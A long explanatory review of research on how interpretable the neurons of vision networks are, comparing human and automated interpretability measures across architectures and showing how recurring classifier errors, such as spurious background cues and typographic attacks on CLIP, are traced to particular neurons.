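where N is the total number of neurons, c is a constant and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, a network with four times as many neurons has 2.3 times as many matched ones, so their share falls to 57% of what it was. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with size.

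The proposed explanation is based on superposition, in which a network represents only its most useful features with separate neurons. If the importance of the r-th most useful feature falls as r^(−β), the number of features with their own neuron grows as N^(1/β). The measured exponents correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. The remaining features share neurons in combinations that differ from network to network, which makes them hard to match.

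The matched neurons also became easier to describe as the models grew. GPT-5.4 judged whether each neuron's top 20 images showed a single coherent feature. In larger models, they did for more of the matched neurons and fewer of the others. This evidence comes from transformers and from top images, so it may not apply to convolutional networks. If it does, it might explain why ResNet-152 has more unique detectors than VGG-16 but fewer per neuron.

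## Are the neurons of deeper and newer networks easier for people to understand?

ResNet-152 had more unique detectors than any other network in the Network Dissection ranking, but a detector count doesn't measure whether people can tell what a typical neuron responds to. Researchers have tested that directly, first with people and then with a program in their place.

There were two reasons to expect the neurons of newer networks to be easier to understand. Networks trained on larger datasets make mistakes that are more like people's, so they may also rely on more human-like features. And a network with more neurons should have less need for superposition, in which concepts share neurons.

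### Nine networks and one test

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the two-choice task, in which people pick which of two new photographs activates a neuron more. They tested nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million adjustable weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million.

| What changes | Networks |
|---|---|
| Depth and width | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
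| Type of building block | ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B |
| Training data (1 million ImageNet photographs or 400 million captioned pictures) | ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50; ViT-B and CLIP ViT-B |
| Training to resist adversarial examples | ResNet-50 and Robust ResNet-50 |

For each network, the researchers repeatedly picked a random layer and then a random neuron in it, until they had 84 neurons for the main test. Drawing from all neurons at once would have favoured the later layers, which usually have more of them. Thirty people judged each neuron. More than 1,900 online workers gave 133,310 responses about 767 neurons, and 76,000 of the responses passed the quality checks.

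With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. No network beat GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did worse. DenseNet-201 has about nine times as many layers as GoogLeNet, but its neurons were no easier to understand.

Most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. The researchers chose enough neurons to detect a gap of 10 percentage points, which they considered the smallest that matters in practice. The study is good evidence against a large improvement, but it could have missed a small one. GoogLeNet may also have had a slight advantage, because its neurons came only from the ends of its modules, while those from the other convolutional networks included some from normalisation layers and convolutions inside the blocks.

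Synthetic reference images helped people less than photographs did in all seven networks where the researchers tried them. The researchers had no method they trusted for making synthetic images for vision transformers. Because earlier work had tuned feature visualisation mostly on GoogLeNet, the researchers adjusted the number of steps and the diversity term separately for each neuron. Robust ResNet-50 did significantly better with synthetic images than every network except GoogLeNet, probably because gradient ascent produces less meaningless noise in a network that resists adversarial examples.

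Layer position made little difference in most of the networks, but in the two CLIP networks the later layers were clearly easier to understand than the early ones. The same architectures trained on ImageNet showed a much weaker trend, so Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make late layers easier to understand and early layers harder.

### Less extreme photographs

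The 80% score comes from test photographs at the two extremes of each neuron's response. For ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme photographs, taken from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activation and the matching points at the low end, but kept the reference images at the extremes.

Scores fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, which is still a very strong response, since only about 12,800 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs activate the neuron more. With synthetic references, scores fell almost to chance. The neurons people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder versions.

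The harder test could seem unfair if a neuron responds to something different at its peak. The researchers plotted the activations of 15 GoogLeNet neurons and found one smooth distribution for each, with no separate group of images at the top. A smooth distribution could still hide a change in what the neuron responds to, as in the ResNet-50 neuron that responds most strongly to snow and more weakly to dogs. But the test was meant to check whether a neuron's top images are a good guide to its other responses, and they are a poor guide if such changes are common.

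### Replacing the person

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons this way would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgements of how similar two images look. Their Machine Interpretability Score is the probability that this substitute chooses correctly:

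1. Measure how similar a test photograph is, on average, to the nine strongly activating references, and subtract its average similarity to the nine weakly activating ones. Call the result D.
2. Do this for both test photographs, and subtract the D of the weakly activating photograph from the D of the strongly activating one.
3. Convert the difference into a probability between 0 and 1.
4. Average the probabilities over 20 pairs of test photographs.

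The conversion in step 3 is

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(D_{\text{strong}} - D_{\text{weak}})\big)$$

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and α sets how quickly the probability rises. Suppose the strongly activating photograph has a similarity of 0.5 to the strong references and 0.2 to the weak ones, so its D is 0.3. The other photograph has similarities of 0.3 and 0.4, so its D is −0.1. The difference is 0.4, and with an α of 5 the probability of a correct choice is 0.88. If the two photographs had the same D, it would be 0.5, a pure guess.

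The researchers set α using 5% of the neurons from the nine-network study and compared the scores with the human ones. The correlation was 0.80 for single neurons, close to the ceiling of about 0.82 that they estimated from the noise in the human scores.

For whole networks, the correlation was 0.98, but this is an easier test. Two older similarity models did just as well at that level, although their correlations for single neurons were only about 0.5 and 0.7. The comparison also uses 14 data points for nine networks, because people took the test in several settings for two of them. Harder questions lower the scores of both people and programs, which raises the correlation even if the program can't tell similar networks apart.

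A more convincing test used the program's scores to predict in advance which neurons people would find easy or hard. From the neurons that nobody had tested in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, the researchers picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring in each network, then recruited 236 people to test them. Participants did best on the neurons predicted to be easy and worst on those predicted to be hard, with random neurons from the earlier study in between. The correlation between the program's scores and the participants' scores was 0.85.

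### 835 networks

The program scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet's the highest.

Networks differed mainly in their worst neurons, since the best ones scored around 0.95 in almost every network. Scores also varied much more within a network than between networks. In ResNet-50, the 42 easiest untested neurons averaged 0.99 and the 42 hardest averaged 0.59. A neuron's network is therefore a poor guide to how easy that neuron is to understand.

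More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5, but the trade-off is not strict. One version of ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 81% and an average score of 0.901, only slightly below the 0.908 of GoogLeNet, which had an accuracy of 69%. Scores dropped more at the top end of accuracy, where a network that combines convolution with the attention mechanism of transformers reached 88% and scored 0.864.

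Scores also fell during training after an initial rise. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs and scored it after each one. Its neurons scored above chance even before training, apparently because many responded to colours. The average jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch, mostly because of the later layers, and then declined as accuracy rose. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as one for blue, a colour that makes a fish slightly more likely, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, high scores partly reflect simple detectors that are easy to understand but explain little about how an accurate network recognises a fish.

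### Late layers and wide layers

From the first layer to the last, scores started high, dipped in the first fifth of the network, rose steadily and dropped again in the last tenth. Wider layers scored higher than narrower ones. To show these trends, the researchers sorted layers into groups, 30 for position and 5 for width, and averaged the scores in each group. The correlations are much stronger for these averages than for single layers.

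| Relation with the score | Between group averages | Between single layers |
|---|---|---|
| Position, convolutional and linear layers | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Position, batch normalisation layers | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Width, convolutional and linear layers | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Width, batch normalisation layers | 0.41 | 0.06 |

For single layers, position therefore accounts for at most about 14% of the variation in scores, and width for at most about 7%. With only 84 neurons per network, the human study could easily have missed trends this weak.

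Zimmermann and colleagues take the result for width as a hint that widening a network, rather than adding layers, could make it easier to understand. This would fit the superposition hypothesis. But they measured each layer's width relative to other layers in the same network, and later layers are usually wider, so the effect of width is hard to separate from that of position. The comparison also can't show what happens when every layer gets wider. WideResNet-50 is a more direct test, and it was no easier to understand than GoogLeNet.

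### Is chance really 50%?

Colin and colleagues challenged the two-choice task in May 2026. They found that people scored above 50% even when the strongly activating references revealed almost nothing about the neuron, because people could choose by elimination. This baseline score was higher for ResNet-50 than for ViT-B/32, which affects the comparison between them.

ResNet-50 scored higher in the nine-network study, at 83% against 80%, but subtracting each network's own baseline reverses the order. The last row of the table shows another way to correct the scores.

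| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Points gained over that baseline | 23 | about 26 |
| Gain as a share of the largest possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

People who start at 60% can improve by at most 40 points, compared with 46.4 for people who start at 53.6%. As a share of the possible gain, the improvements for the two networks are nearly equal. The critique therefore removes ResNet-50's lead, which was only three points, but doesn't show that the transformer is easier to understand.

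This correction isn't possible for the full ranking, because Colin and colleagues measured the baseline for only two of the nine networks. The Machine Interpretability Score may have the same problem, because its formula includes the similarity to the weakly activating references, so elimination can also raise the score.

### Pointing and describing

In Colin and colleagues' own tasks, people click on a feature in a new photograph or describe it in words, so they can't answer by elimination. A click scores 50 if it lands on a point with average activation and 100 if it lands on the peak, which makes scores comparable between a feature that covers half the image and one that covers a small spot. A language model measures how closely different people's descriptions of the same feature agree.

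The researchers also used a different method to choose which features to test. For each network, they selected the three features that contributed most to its prediction on each of 559 ImageNet photographs. This gave about 500 to 1,300 features per network, all from the final layer. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

| Network | Training | Median click score | Agreement between descriptions |
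|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| CLIP | Captioned pictures | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Captioned pictures | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | No labels | 71.0 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | No labels | 79.6 | 0.458 |

ViT-B, trained with class labels, did better than all four of the newer general-purpose networks, which are about the same size. This suggests that newer kinds of training can make features harder to understand, at least for sparse autoencoder features in vision transformers. The results can't show an effect of depth, because ViT-S and ViT-B have the same number of layers and differ in width.

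Colin and colleagues conclude that a network's performance is a poor guide to how easy it is to understand, since none of the correlations they measured was significant. But they measured only six networks, so a correlation had to be very strong to reach significance. Their correlations with ImageNet accuracy were between −0.48 and −0.60, about the same as in the study of 835 networks, which drew a different conclusion.

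The best predictor was how concentrated a feature's activation is. Networks whose features respond to small, well-defined areas had higher click scores, with a correlation of 0.91, and descriptions of their features also agreed more. This seems to conflict with the nine-network study, where the contrast within a neuron's activation map did not reliably predict how well people understood it, but that study compared neurons within a network, while Colin and colleagues compared the averages of whole networks. The tasks also differ, and a small area would naturally help people decide where to click.

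### SemanticLens and the last neurons

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* uses measures that involve no choice between photographs. The method crops a neuron's top-activating images to the relevant part and uses a large vision model to turn each crop into a vector. A neuron's clarity is the average similarity between its crops:

$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(v_i, v_j)$$

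Here n is the number of crops and v_i is the vector for crop i. To measure polysemanticity, the method divides the crops into two clusters and calculates how different the clusters are. Redundancy is the average similarity between each neuron and the neuron most like it. In user studies with more than 218 people, the measures of clarity, polysemanticity and similarity between neurons each had a correlation above 0.74 with people's judgements.

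In the researchers' comparison of popular ImageNet networks, smaller and less accurate convolutional networks were generally less interpretable, as were vision transformers. ResNet-18's neurons were more polysemantic than ResNet-101's, which the researchers attribute to ResNet-18's narrow final layer of 512 neurons. ResNet-101 has 2,048 neurons in that layer, and more of them resembled one another. Because ResNet-101 is both deeper and wider, the comparison doesn't separate the effects of depth and width.

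Training affected how clear the neurons were, even when the architecture stayed the same. Of two ResNet-50s, the one trained more extensively had clearer neurons. Penalising total activation during training made neurons clearer, less polysemantic and less redundant. Dropout made the neurons of VGG-13 clearer but more redundant, and had little effect on those of ResNet-34 and ResNet-50.

### Why the rankings disagree

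The Machine Interpretability Score ranks GoogLeNet first and more accurate networks lower, while SemanticLens rates the less accurate convolutional networks lower. One likely reason for the disagreement is that the Machine Interpretability Score averages over nearly the whole network, while SemanticLens compared networks only by the neurons just before the output. Suppose a small network scores 0.91 in each of its first nine layers and 0.80 in its last, while a large one scores 0.86 in each of its first nine and 0.90 in its last. The small network has the higher average, 0.90 to 0.86, but the lower score in the last layer.

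The mix of networks also matters, because the 835 networks include many transformers and other designs without convolutions. If these are both more accurate and harder to understand, they could produce a negative correlation between accuracy and ease of understanding even if the more accurate ResNets were easier to understand. The two methods do partly agree, since both give vision transformers lower scores than the better convolutional networks.

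The effect of longer training is harder to explain in this way. It lowered the Machine Interpretability Score after the first epoch but was associated with greater clarity in SemanticLens. The layers differ here too, but the conflicting results may be due to the measures. DreamSim compares the overall look of whole photographs, including their colours, whereas SemanticLens compares crops by what they show. A neuron for blue might have the sea, the sky and a blue car among its top images. These look alike but have different subjects, so the neuron could score well with DreamSim and badly with SemanticLens. Longer training would then replace neurons that score well with DreamSim with ones that score well with SemanticLens.

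Finally, a network can look harder to understand because its concepts don't line up with single neurons. Zimmermann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on one layer of GoogLeNet and one of ResNet-50. In the GoogLeNet layer, the neurons scored 0.912 and the autoencoder features scored about the same. In the ResNet-50 layer, the score rose from 0.854 for neurons to as much as 0.922 for features, with ten times as many features as neurons. They tested only one layer of each network, but the results suggest that GoogLeNet leads partly because every network is judged by its single neurons.

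## How are recurring mistakes traced to particular neurons?

If a classifier labels dozens of fountains "fireboat", the photographs probably share something that the network associates with fireboats. Researchers call this a systematic error, whereas a single mislabeled fountain may just be an unusual photograph. Each neuron adds a measurable amount to the score of each class, so examining these contributions can suggest what the shared cue is.

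### Comparing the wrong class with the right one

A full investigation has five steps, though few studies take all of them:

1. Collect errors of one kind, such as fountains labelled "fireboat", and some fountains that the network gets right.
2. Calculate how much each neuron adds to the score of the wrong class and to the score of the right class, and subtract.
3. Look at the top-activating photographs and feature visualisations of the neurons with the largest differences.
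4. State the suspected cue in words, such as "jets of water".
5. Add the cue to new photographs, or remove it from the misclassified ones, and check whether the network's answer changes as predicted.

Step 2 is exact when the last convolutional neurons feed a linear output. The gap between the two scores is then

$$S_{\text{wrong}} - S_{\text{right}} = (b_{\text{wrong}} - b_{\text{right}}) + \sum_j (w_{\text{wrong},j} - w_{\text{right},j})\,\bar a_j$$

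where ā_j is the average of neuron j's activation map, the w are its weights for the two classes and the b are constants. The network prefers the wrong class when the gap is positive.

Here is an invented example with three neurons and equal constants:

| Neuron | Weight for "fireboat" | Weight for "fountain" | Activation on the errors | Effect on the gap | Activation on correctly labelled fountains | Effect on the gap |
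|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water jet | 1.5 | 0.9 | 4.0 | +2.4 | 2.0 | +1.2 |
| Open water | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Stone basin | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.2 | 2.5 | −3.0 |
| Total | | | | +1.2 | | −1.8 |

The open-water neuron has no effect on the choice between "fireboat" and "fountain", because it adds 4.0 to both scores. Someone who looked only at the "fireboat" score, to which the water-jet neuron adds 6.0 and the open-water neuron adds 4.0, might suspect both neurons of causing the mistake.

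The gap is 3.0 higher on the mislabelled fountains than on the correctly labelled ones. The water-jet neuron accounts for only 1.2 of that difference, and the other 1.8 comes from the stone-basin neuron, which is less active than usual. So the network mislabels these fountains mostly because the basin is hard to see, and a search for unusually active neurons would miss this cause.

These numbers also give predictions for step 5. If an editor removes the jets and the first neuron's activation falls to 0, the gap becomes −1.2. If the editor instead makes the basin as visible as usual, the gap becomes −0.6. Either change should bring back the answer "fountain".

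Without step 5, the explanation is plausible but untested. The "water jet" neuron might respond to any white streak against a dark background, and pictures of its strongest responses might not show this. Jets might also be common in photographs taken from far away, where the basin is small. Removing only the jets would separate these possibilities, especially if covering an equal area elsewhere in the photograph had no effect.

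A successful edit shows that the network relies on the cue, but the cue could still act through other neurons. To test this, a researcher could add the jets while holding the neuron at its usual activation. If the answer no longer changes, the cue works through that neuron.

### One gardener

Zhou and colleagues explained individual mistakes with a version of steps 2 and 3. They trained a linear classifier to recognise human actions from the final features of a ResNet-152 trained on Places365. For each photograph, they ranked the neurons by activation times weight for the predicted class, then outlined the area where each of the highest-ranked neurons was most active. In a photograph correctly labelled "gardening", these neurons detected a person, an arm, a plate and a potted plant.

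The classifier labelled another photograph of gardening "cutting vegetables". Its second-ranked neuron, a table detector, had responded to the ground, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that this caused the mistake.

That is plausible, since people usually cut vegetables at a table. However, the ranking used only the score for "cutting vegetables", and the table neuron might have added just as much to "gardening". Zhou and colleagues also didn't silence the neuron or change the ground in the photograph, and one photograph isn't enough to tell whether the mistake recurs.

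### Dumbbells with arms

Feature visualisation can suggest which cues a network relies on before anyone has collected its errors. In 2015, Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka of Google published *Inceptionism*, the blog post that led to the image generator DeepDream. Their generated pictures of dumbbells included muscular arms, apparently because so many training images showed people holding dumbbells that the network learned the arm as part of the object. This explanation fits Ghorbani and Zou's finding that a filter for people with visible arms mattered for "dumbbell" in a later network.

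The pictures show an association between arms and dumbbells, which may or may not cause mistakes. Finding out would require testing the network on images of arms without dumbbells and of dumbbells lying on the floor.

*Activation Atlas* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) carried out such a test. It groups similar patterns of activity that a very large number of photographs produce in a layer of GoogLeNet, and generates a picture for each group. Comparing the groups that favour one class over a similar one can reveal odd cues. For example, noodles favoured "wok" over "frying pan", and something like the stitching on a baseball favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale". When the researchers pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, GoogLeNet labelled it a great white shark. The atlas uses patterns across a whole layer, so the test links the mistake to a mixture of neurons.

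### Predicting mistakes from neuron labels

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* uses the labels of single neurons to predict mistakes. Mu and Andreas looked at the neurons with the largest weights for each class in a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. Many of the connections made sense, such as neurons for water, foliage and rivers supporting "swimming hole". Other labels pointed to shortcuts or polysemantic neurons, which the researchers exploited by editing photographs by hand.

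One neuron that supports "swimming hole" responds to water that isn't blue. Making the water in a photograph blue changed the network's answer to "grotto". A neuron that supports "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room".

They also tested the edited photographs on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161. Many of the networks made the blue-water mistake, which suggests that it comes from their shared training photographs. The networks range from 8 to 161 layers deep, so the bias isn't limited to shallow or deep ones. The igloo mistake did not carry over in the same way and seems to be specific to the ResNet-18.

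If the pasted object was too small, the network still predicted the original class. With larger objects, the igloo edit worked quite reliably, but a similar edit that turned a street into a "fire escape" was less reliable.

A correct prediction is stronger evidence than an explanation made afterwards. But these are a few chosen examples, so they don't show how often such predictions fail. The edits also don't show that the igloo had its effect through the labelled neuron, since a pasted object changes the activity of many neurons. Mu and Andreas warn against relying too heavily on neuron labels as causal proof.

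### Which classes depend on spurious features?

Singla and Feizi (2021) point out in *Salient ImageNet* that methods that start from errors can miss spurious features. A network can classify every test photograph of a class correctly because of a spurious feature. Barlow, an earlier tool that used decision trees to find groups of photographs with many errors, would not detect the problem in such a case.

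Singla and Feizi therefore started from the classes. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, because visualizations of the neurons in such networks are usually clearer. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they picked the five final neurons that added most to the class score on average across the photographs the network assigns to that class.

This gave 1,160 pairs of a neuron and a class. For each pair, five Mechanical Turk workers decided whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. They saw the five photographs that activated the neuron most, heatmaps, and versions of the photographs altered to activate it more. The altered versions could settle doubtful cases, such as when a heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires around it.

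For 160 pairs in 93 classes, most workers chose a separate object or the background. This was true of all five neurons for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

Singla and Feizi then tested whether ordinary networks use these features. They took the 65 photographs of the class that most strongly activated the neuron and added random noise to either the spurious region or the object. The clearest result was for "drake", the male duck. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the unaltered photographs. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any part of the bird lowered it by no more than 4.6 points.

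In 34 of the 93 classes, some spurious region mattered at least 20 points more than some part of the object. This figure may exaggerate the problem, because each class has five features and the comparison can pick the most unequal pair. When Singla and Feizi averaged over classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on the objects. That is still worrying, because background noise should hardly affect a network that recognised the objects themselves.

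Some pairs of classes also shared a spurious feature. Tree branches were important for both the titi, a monkey, and the junco, a bird. Food was important for both "plate" and "ice cream".

The neurons in this survey belong to the adversarially trained network, and the noise tests used other networks. Although the results connect "drake" to water, they therefore don't identify which neurons in the standard ResNet-50 are responsible.

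### When the cue alone is enough

People also use context to recognise things, so a spurious feature isn't always a problem. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, call a spurious feature harmful if it can make a network predict an object that is absent. A bird feeder, for example, is harmful if the network labels a photo of an empty feeder as a hummingbird.

Neuhaus and colleagues searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes, again with an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each photograph, they listed how much each of the 2,048 final neurons adds to the class score. Then they applied principal component analysis, which finds the mixtures of neurons along which the photographs of a class differ most. The class score becomes

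$$S_k(x) = \text{constant} + \sum_l \alpha_l(x)$$

where α_l(x) is the contribution of mixture l to the score of photograph x. A feeder that appears in some hummingbird photographs and not in others should stand out as one of these mixtures.

They generated a picture for each of the 128 mixtures that varied most, starting from plain grey. For each class, they kept the ten pictures that the network assigned to that class with the highest confidence. For example, if a picture shows a feeder but no bird, and the network still classifies it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder is probably harmful. One person checked all the classes in about 13 hours, at 45 seconds per class. After a second person reviewed the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

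The feeder is fully visible in about 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds. Other such cues were graffiti for "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves for "koala". When Neuhaus and colleagues applied their method to Singla and Feizi's own network, the top five mixtures for "hummingbird" included the feeder, which the top five single neurons had missed because they responded to similar sets of photographs. Mixtures therefore seem better at finding a cue that only some photographs of a class contain.

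To confirm the features, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that contained the cue but not the object. They ranked 9 million images from OpenImages by α_l and examined the top ones. The network classified some photographs of bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

The invented fountains also have a real counterpart. Jets of water appear more often in the training photographs of "fireboat" than in those of "fountain", and networks mislabel many fountains that have jets as "fireboat".

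The researchers then built a test set with 75 photographs for each of 100 features. They used AUC to measure how well a network's probability for the class separates real examples of the class from photographs that contain only the cue.

| Network | Training data | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.803 |
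| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet first | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | Larger ImageNet first | 0.917 |

An AUC of 0.803 means that in about one in five comparisons, the photograph without the object gets the higher probability. Training on the larger ImageNet collection probably helps because it has separate classes for things such as flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. Even so, "flagpole" and "bookshop" remained strongly affected.

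The scores don't measure how often networks misclassify an empty feeder, because a photograph entered the test set only if at least two of four networks had already made that mistake. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was also at a disadvantage, since the photographs were picked using its own mixtures. Differences among the other networks are more meaningful, although those networks differ in training and architecture as well as depth.

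### A mistake with a known cause

In most of these cases, no one knows for certain why the network makes the mistake, so it is hard to check whether a method finds the right cause. In *Caption-Driven Explainability*, Koller, Dravid and colleagues (2025) introduced a known cause by training a ResNet-50 to tell handwritten fives from eights using only red fives and green eights. A network that relied on colour could separate these perfectly but would fail on digits with random colours.

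Koller and colleagues move parts of the network into CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They find activation maps in the ResNet-50 that correlate with maps in CLIP's image encoder, and replace the CLIP maps with them. The modified CLIP then compares the digits with captions that mention colours and shapes. It matched them mainly by colour, but when the maps came from a network trained on grey digits, shape mattered more.

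The method got the right answer in both cases, but the test was easy because there were two candidate causes and the captions named both. The result also describes the network as a whole, since the swap involves 3,840 activation maps at once.

### Written words

CLIP itself makes a distinctive kind of mistake. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues studied versions of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder and found neurons that respond to the same subject whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. The best known responds to spiders, Spider-Man and the word "spider".

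One neuron in CLIP responded both to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs, which suggests that writing could produce the same label as the object. When the researchers put dollar signs over a photograph of a poodle, CLIP labelled it a piggy bank. It also labelled an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod" as an iPod. Researchers call these typographic attacks.

The poodle example is one of the better cases of tracing a mistake to a neuron, because the neuron's responses suggested a specific and rather unlikely edit to the image. The apple example is weaker evidence about any single neuron, because a large part of CLIP may have learned to read. It was trained on pictures with captions, and a caption often repeats the words in its picture.

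### Confusing similar classes

Many recurring mistakes involve two classes that look alike, with no misleading background. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) arranged the errors of ImageNet classifiers in a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network mistakes each class for each other class. When they placed similar classes next to each other, more than 98% of the errors fell into two blocks, one for natural things and one for artefacts. These blocks contained smaller ones, such as one for dog breeds.

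The researchers built a tool called Blocks that connects this table to the neurons. For "strawberry", the four most relevant neurons in a middle layer of GoogLeNet responded to red objects, dotted objects, objects with bumps and triangular natural objects. GoogLeNet often got unripe strawberries and grey photographs of strawberries wrong because they didn't activate the red-object neuron. An inactive neuron also explains the mistake with the stone basin in the invented example.

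They also tested colour directly by turning all the validation photographs grey. Precision, the share of photographs assigned to a group that really belong to it, fell by 60% for fruit and 67% for dishes of food. It fell by only 3% for wheeled vehicles and didn't change for electronic equipment. The small drop for vehicles shows that grey photographs don't confuse the network in general. Precision also fell for some artefacts with a typical colour, including lifeboats (84%) and tennis balls (58%).

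The grey photographs are good evidence that GoogLeNet needs colour to recognise fruit, but weaker evidence about the red-object neuron, because removing colour affects every neuron that uses colour. A better test of that neuron would be to activate it artificially while GoogLeNet processes a grey photograph of a strawberry.

Some confusions come from overlapping class labels rather than from particular neurons. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "monitor" and "desktop computer", which often appear together. Alsallakh and colleagues estimate that overlaps like these affect about 5% of the classes. Looking for the neuron behind such an error would probably turn one up anyway, because some neuron always has the largest difference in weights, so it makes sense to check the labels first.

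A few mistakes also seem related to depth. GoogLeNet separates similar classes better than AlexNet does, but it is worse at some classes with simple features, such as "ping-pong ball" and "horizontal bar". A linear classifier trained on GoogLeNet's middle layers recognised these classes better than the network's own output did, so the middle layers contained useful information that the later layers used less well. GoogLeNet and AlexNet differ in more than depth, but comparing layers within GoogLeNet avoids that problem.

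### Mistakes without a visible cue

Adversarial images contain no cue that a person could name. When an attack made the network classify a photograph of a ski resort as a bedroom, Bau and colleagues found that the bed, head and sofa neurons responded more strongly in places where the photograph showed none of these things.

This describes the mistake in familiar terms but doesn't explain why such small changes make a bed neuron respond to snow. The attack searches for any change of pixels that raises the score for "bedroom" and lowers the score for "ski resort", so it has to change the activations of the neurons that most affect those scores. The result therefore mainly confirms that ablation had identified the right neurons.

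### Following a mistake through several layers

Comparing two class scores traces a mistake only as far back as the last convolutional layer. If the table neuron responded to the ground, the reason lies in earlier layers. *Visual Concept Connectomes* (Kowal and colleagues, 2024) draws a graph of the concepts in each layer, whose connections measure how much one concept affects another. However, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) object in *NeurFlow* that such graphs can't identify which parts of the network are responsible for a concept.

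NeurFlow builds a graph of neurons, starting at the output neuron for a class. It finds the neurons in the preceding layer that influence the output neuron most, usually 16, then does the same for each of those neurons and continues backwards. To measure influence, it uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient as an activation rises from zero to its actual value. Averaging avoids overlooking a neuron whose gradient is zero only because the score has already levelled off.

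Neurons that respond to similar image patches form a group, and a neuron with several meanings can belong to more than one. To measure whether an image contains a group's concept, NeurFlow calculates

$$M = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{s \in G}\ln\frac{a_s}{a_s^{\max}}\Big)$$

where G is the group, a_s is the activation of neuron s and a_s^max is the highest activation it reaches on the dataset. M is high only if all the neurons respond. Two neurons at 90% and 1% of their maximums give an M of about 0.09, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.46. A polysemantic neuron that responds to something else therefore can't produce a high value by itself.

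Cao and colleagues used NeurFlow to study photographs that a ResNet-50 wrongly labelled "bee". Younghyun Kim and colleagues had found in 2024 that captions of such photographs often mention flower petals. The captions alone couldn't show that petals caused the mistakes, since petals might just be common in these photographs.

In the last block of the network, NeurFlow found groups of neurons for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. Most of the photographs wrongly labelled "bee" had high values for petals and green backgrounds. When the researchers silenced the neurons in these groups, the probabilities changed drastically and the network no longer predicted "bee". Silencing random neurons had almost no effect. The images whose "bee" score fell most when the researchers silenced a group contained petals or green backgrounds.

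*NeurFlow* provides stronger evidence about the neurons than most of the other cases, because the researchers silenced the neurons. But they didn't edit the photographs. A group that responds to petals might also respond to something else in the same pictures, such as the shape of an insect on a flower. Painting out only the petals would test whether they are the cue. The earlier paper, *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used edited photographs but didn't silence neurons.

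The most recent work focuses even less on single neurons. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, treat the values of all channels at one position as a single vector and look for concepts among these vectors. They trace each vector back to the pixels that produced it and use integrated gradients to connect concepts in different layers. They chose this measure after testing several, inserting and deleting concepts in one layer and recording the effect on a later one.

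Kim and colleagues' graph can trace a single photograph through the network, while Visual Concept Connectomes summarise a whole class. They use the graph to compare the main routes through the network for correctly classified, misclassified and adversarial images. It can show which layer evidence for the wrong class appears in, but each point in the graph represents a direction across many channels rather than a single neuron.

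*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which studies vision transformers, argues that circuits made of neurons show what information a network encodes but not how that information travels. It therefore looks for the connections that matter for each class.

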